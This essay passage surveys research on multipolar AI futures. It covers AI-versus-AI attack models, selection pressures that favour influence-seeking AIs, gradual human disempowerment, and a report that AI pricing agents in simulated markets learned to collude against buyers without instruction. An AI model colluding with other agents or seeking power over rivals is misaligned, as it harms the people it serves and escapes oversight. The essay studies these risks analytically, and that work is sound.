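Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein (2023), in *The Polarity Problem*, argue that humans would probably be safer with several superintelligent AIs than with one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one AI defeats all the others, there is only a 10% chance that it shares those values. If many survive, about a tenth of them will share human values, and people might also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. The main exception is a long war between AIs, in which people could die as bystanders.

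This argument depends on the AIs' values varying independently. If their developers all used similar training methods, a hundred AIs could share the same flaw. Even if a tenth of the AIs were allies, they might protect people very little. Under the ratio form of the contest success function, allies with 10% of the fighting strength would keep 10% of what both sides fought over if the exponent m was 1, but only about 1% if m was 2.

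In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model, the first AI defeats the second if:

attack time < lag + defence time

If a second AI's development is 15 days behind the first's, an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3, the second AI is ready on day 18 and survives. If both AIs worked ten times as fast but the lag stayed at 15 days, the attack would be ready in 3 days, long before the second AI had caught up. A general increase in capability can therefore favour a single winner unless the lag shrinks too.

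They suggest that small investments in cybersecurity tend to favour attackers, because an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. Larger investments may favour defenders, who could find and fix most of the flaws. In the model, the first AI attacks as soon as it can, so we can't use it to work out when AIs would rather trade with each other.

### Competition that nobody controls

People could lose their place in a shared system even if no AI decided to exclude them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and armies will favour AIs that gain influence, whatever their designers want. Natural selection requires only variation, some way for traits to persist, and some variants spreading better than others. AIs could meet all three conditions as developers copy successful systems and abandon the rest.

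In a made-up example, 90% of AI resources belong to systems that spend part of their income on protecting people and grow by 80% a year. The other 10% belong to systems that spend nothing on people and double every year. After twenty years, the systems that don't protect people would have 48% of all resources without needing to attack anyone.

The protective systems would still have more than 100,000 times the resources they started with, even though selection had reduced their relative power. That loss of relative power would harm people mainly if the faster-growing systems could outbid them for land and energy or win a later fight. Hendrycks also thinks people can change what competition rewards, for example by designing AIs with safer motives and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

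Others hope that competition will instead remove uncooperative AIs, because customers and regulators will reject them. Trivedi and colleagues reply that this works only if agents meet repeatedly, recognise each other, and can punish cheating before it does too much damage. But AI systems often act anonymously or through intermediaries, and their developers can retrain them. In simulated markets, AI pricing agents have also learned to cooperate with each other at buyers' expense, keeping prices above competitive levels without anyone telling them to collude.

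### Training against a fixed world

Trivedi and colleagues also argue that the usual way of building AI prepares it poorly for a shared system. Developers train and test models mostly on data and benchmarks that don't react to what a model does, whereas people, institutions and other AIs do react. If a model exploits a pattern in their behaviour, they have reason to change that behaviour, and the pattern disappears. Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of optimisation "self-undermining" and expect the problem to get worse as models become more capable.

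They imagine competing AI assistants that make extra restaurant bookings to guarantee their users a table. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing programs raise prices because demand seems high. Each AI does its own job well, but the evening ends with empty tables in fully booked restaurants and hundreds of people who can't get dinner.

Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a superintelligent AI could predict how everyone would react, because its arrival creates situations for which no past data exist, and people may change their behaviour once they know that it is predicting them. They add that even perfect predictions wouldn't make the AI's decisions legitimate, since people in an open society expect to be able to challenge decisions that affect them.

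The argument about legitimacy is strongest when people can still resist or withdraw. An AI with overwhelming power could ignore their objections, and it might keep learning after its release instead of relying on past data. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation broadly, as the process by which a society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones. An AI could do badly by this standard and still trade whenever trade benefits it. They argue for changing research methods, including using tests in which the other agents adapt, but they don't measure whether models built that way would cooperate more.

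### A larger economy that needs people less

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence simply because AI replaces their work. Economies and governments serve human interests partly because they depend on people as workers, consumers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AIs took over most of these roles, these institutions would have less reason to look after people, even if every AI did what its owner wanted.

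The economy could grow enormously at the same time. In an economy that produces 100, people might earn 60 in wages and 40 from the capital they own. If AI raises output to 1,000 but wages fall to 10, the other 990 goes to the owners of capital.

| | Total output | Wages | People's income from capital | People's total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| After AI, if people own all capital | 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
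| After AI, if people own 5% of capital | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 60 |

The AIs expand the system by the same amount in both cases, but people become ten times richer in one and lose 40% of their income in the other. Even when people own all the capital, a few of them may own most of it.

Workers in this economy would also lose most of their bargaining power. A general strike, which could once have stopped nearly all production, would withhold work worth only 1% of output. A government that taxed AI companies would have less reason to fear such a strike, or to pay for schools and hospitals to keep its workforce productive. Kulveit and colleagues add that losses in one area can spread to others, for instance when companies use their new wealth to influence the laws that govern them.

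Human skills may also decline. Trivedi and colleagues describe radiologists who rely on AI diagnoses and gradually lose the ability to notice its mistakes. The AI then learns from their confirmations, so people notice fewer of its errors. The hospital may still treat more patients than before, but its doctors would find it harder to refuse the AI's advice or work without it.

People could still protect themselves by securing a lasting share of AI capital while governments depend on their work and taxes, and by using AI to organise and monitor officials. But owning capital would protect them only as long as courts and police enforced their claims, which is less certain if AIs do most of the enforcing and the people who control those AIs no longer need anyone else's support.
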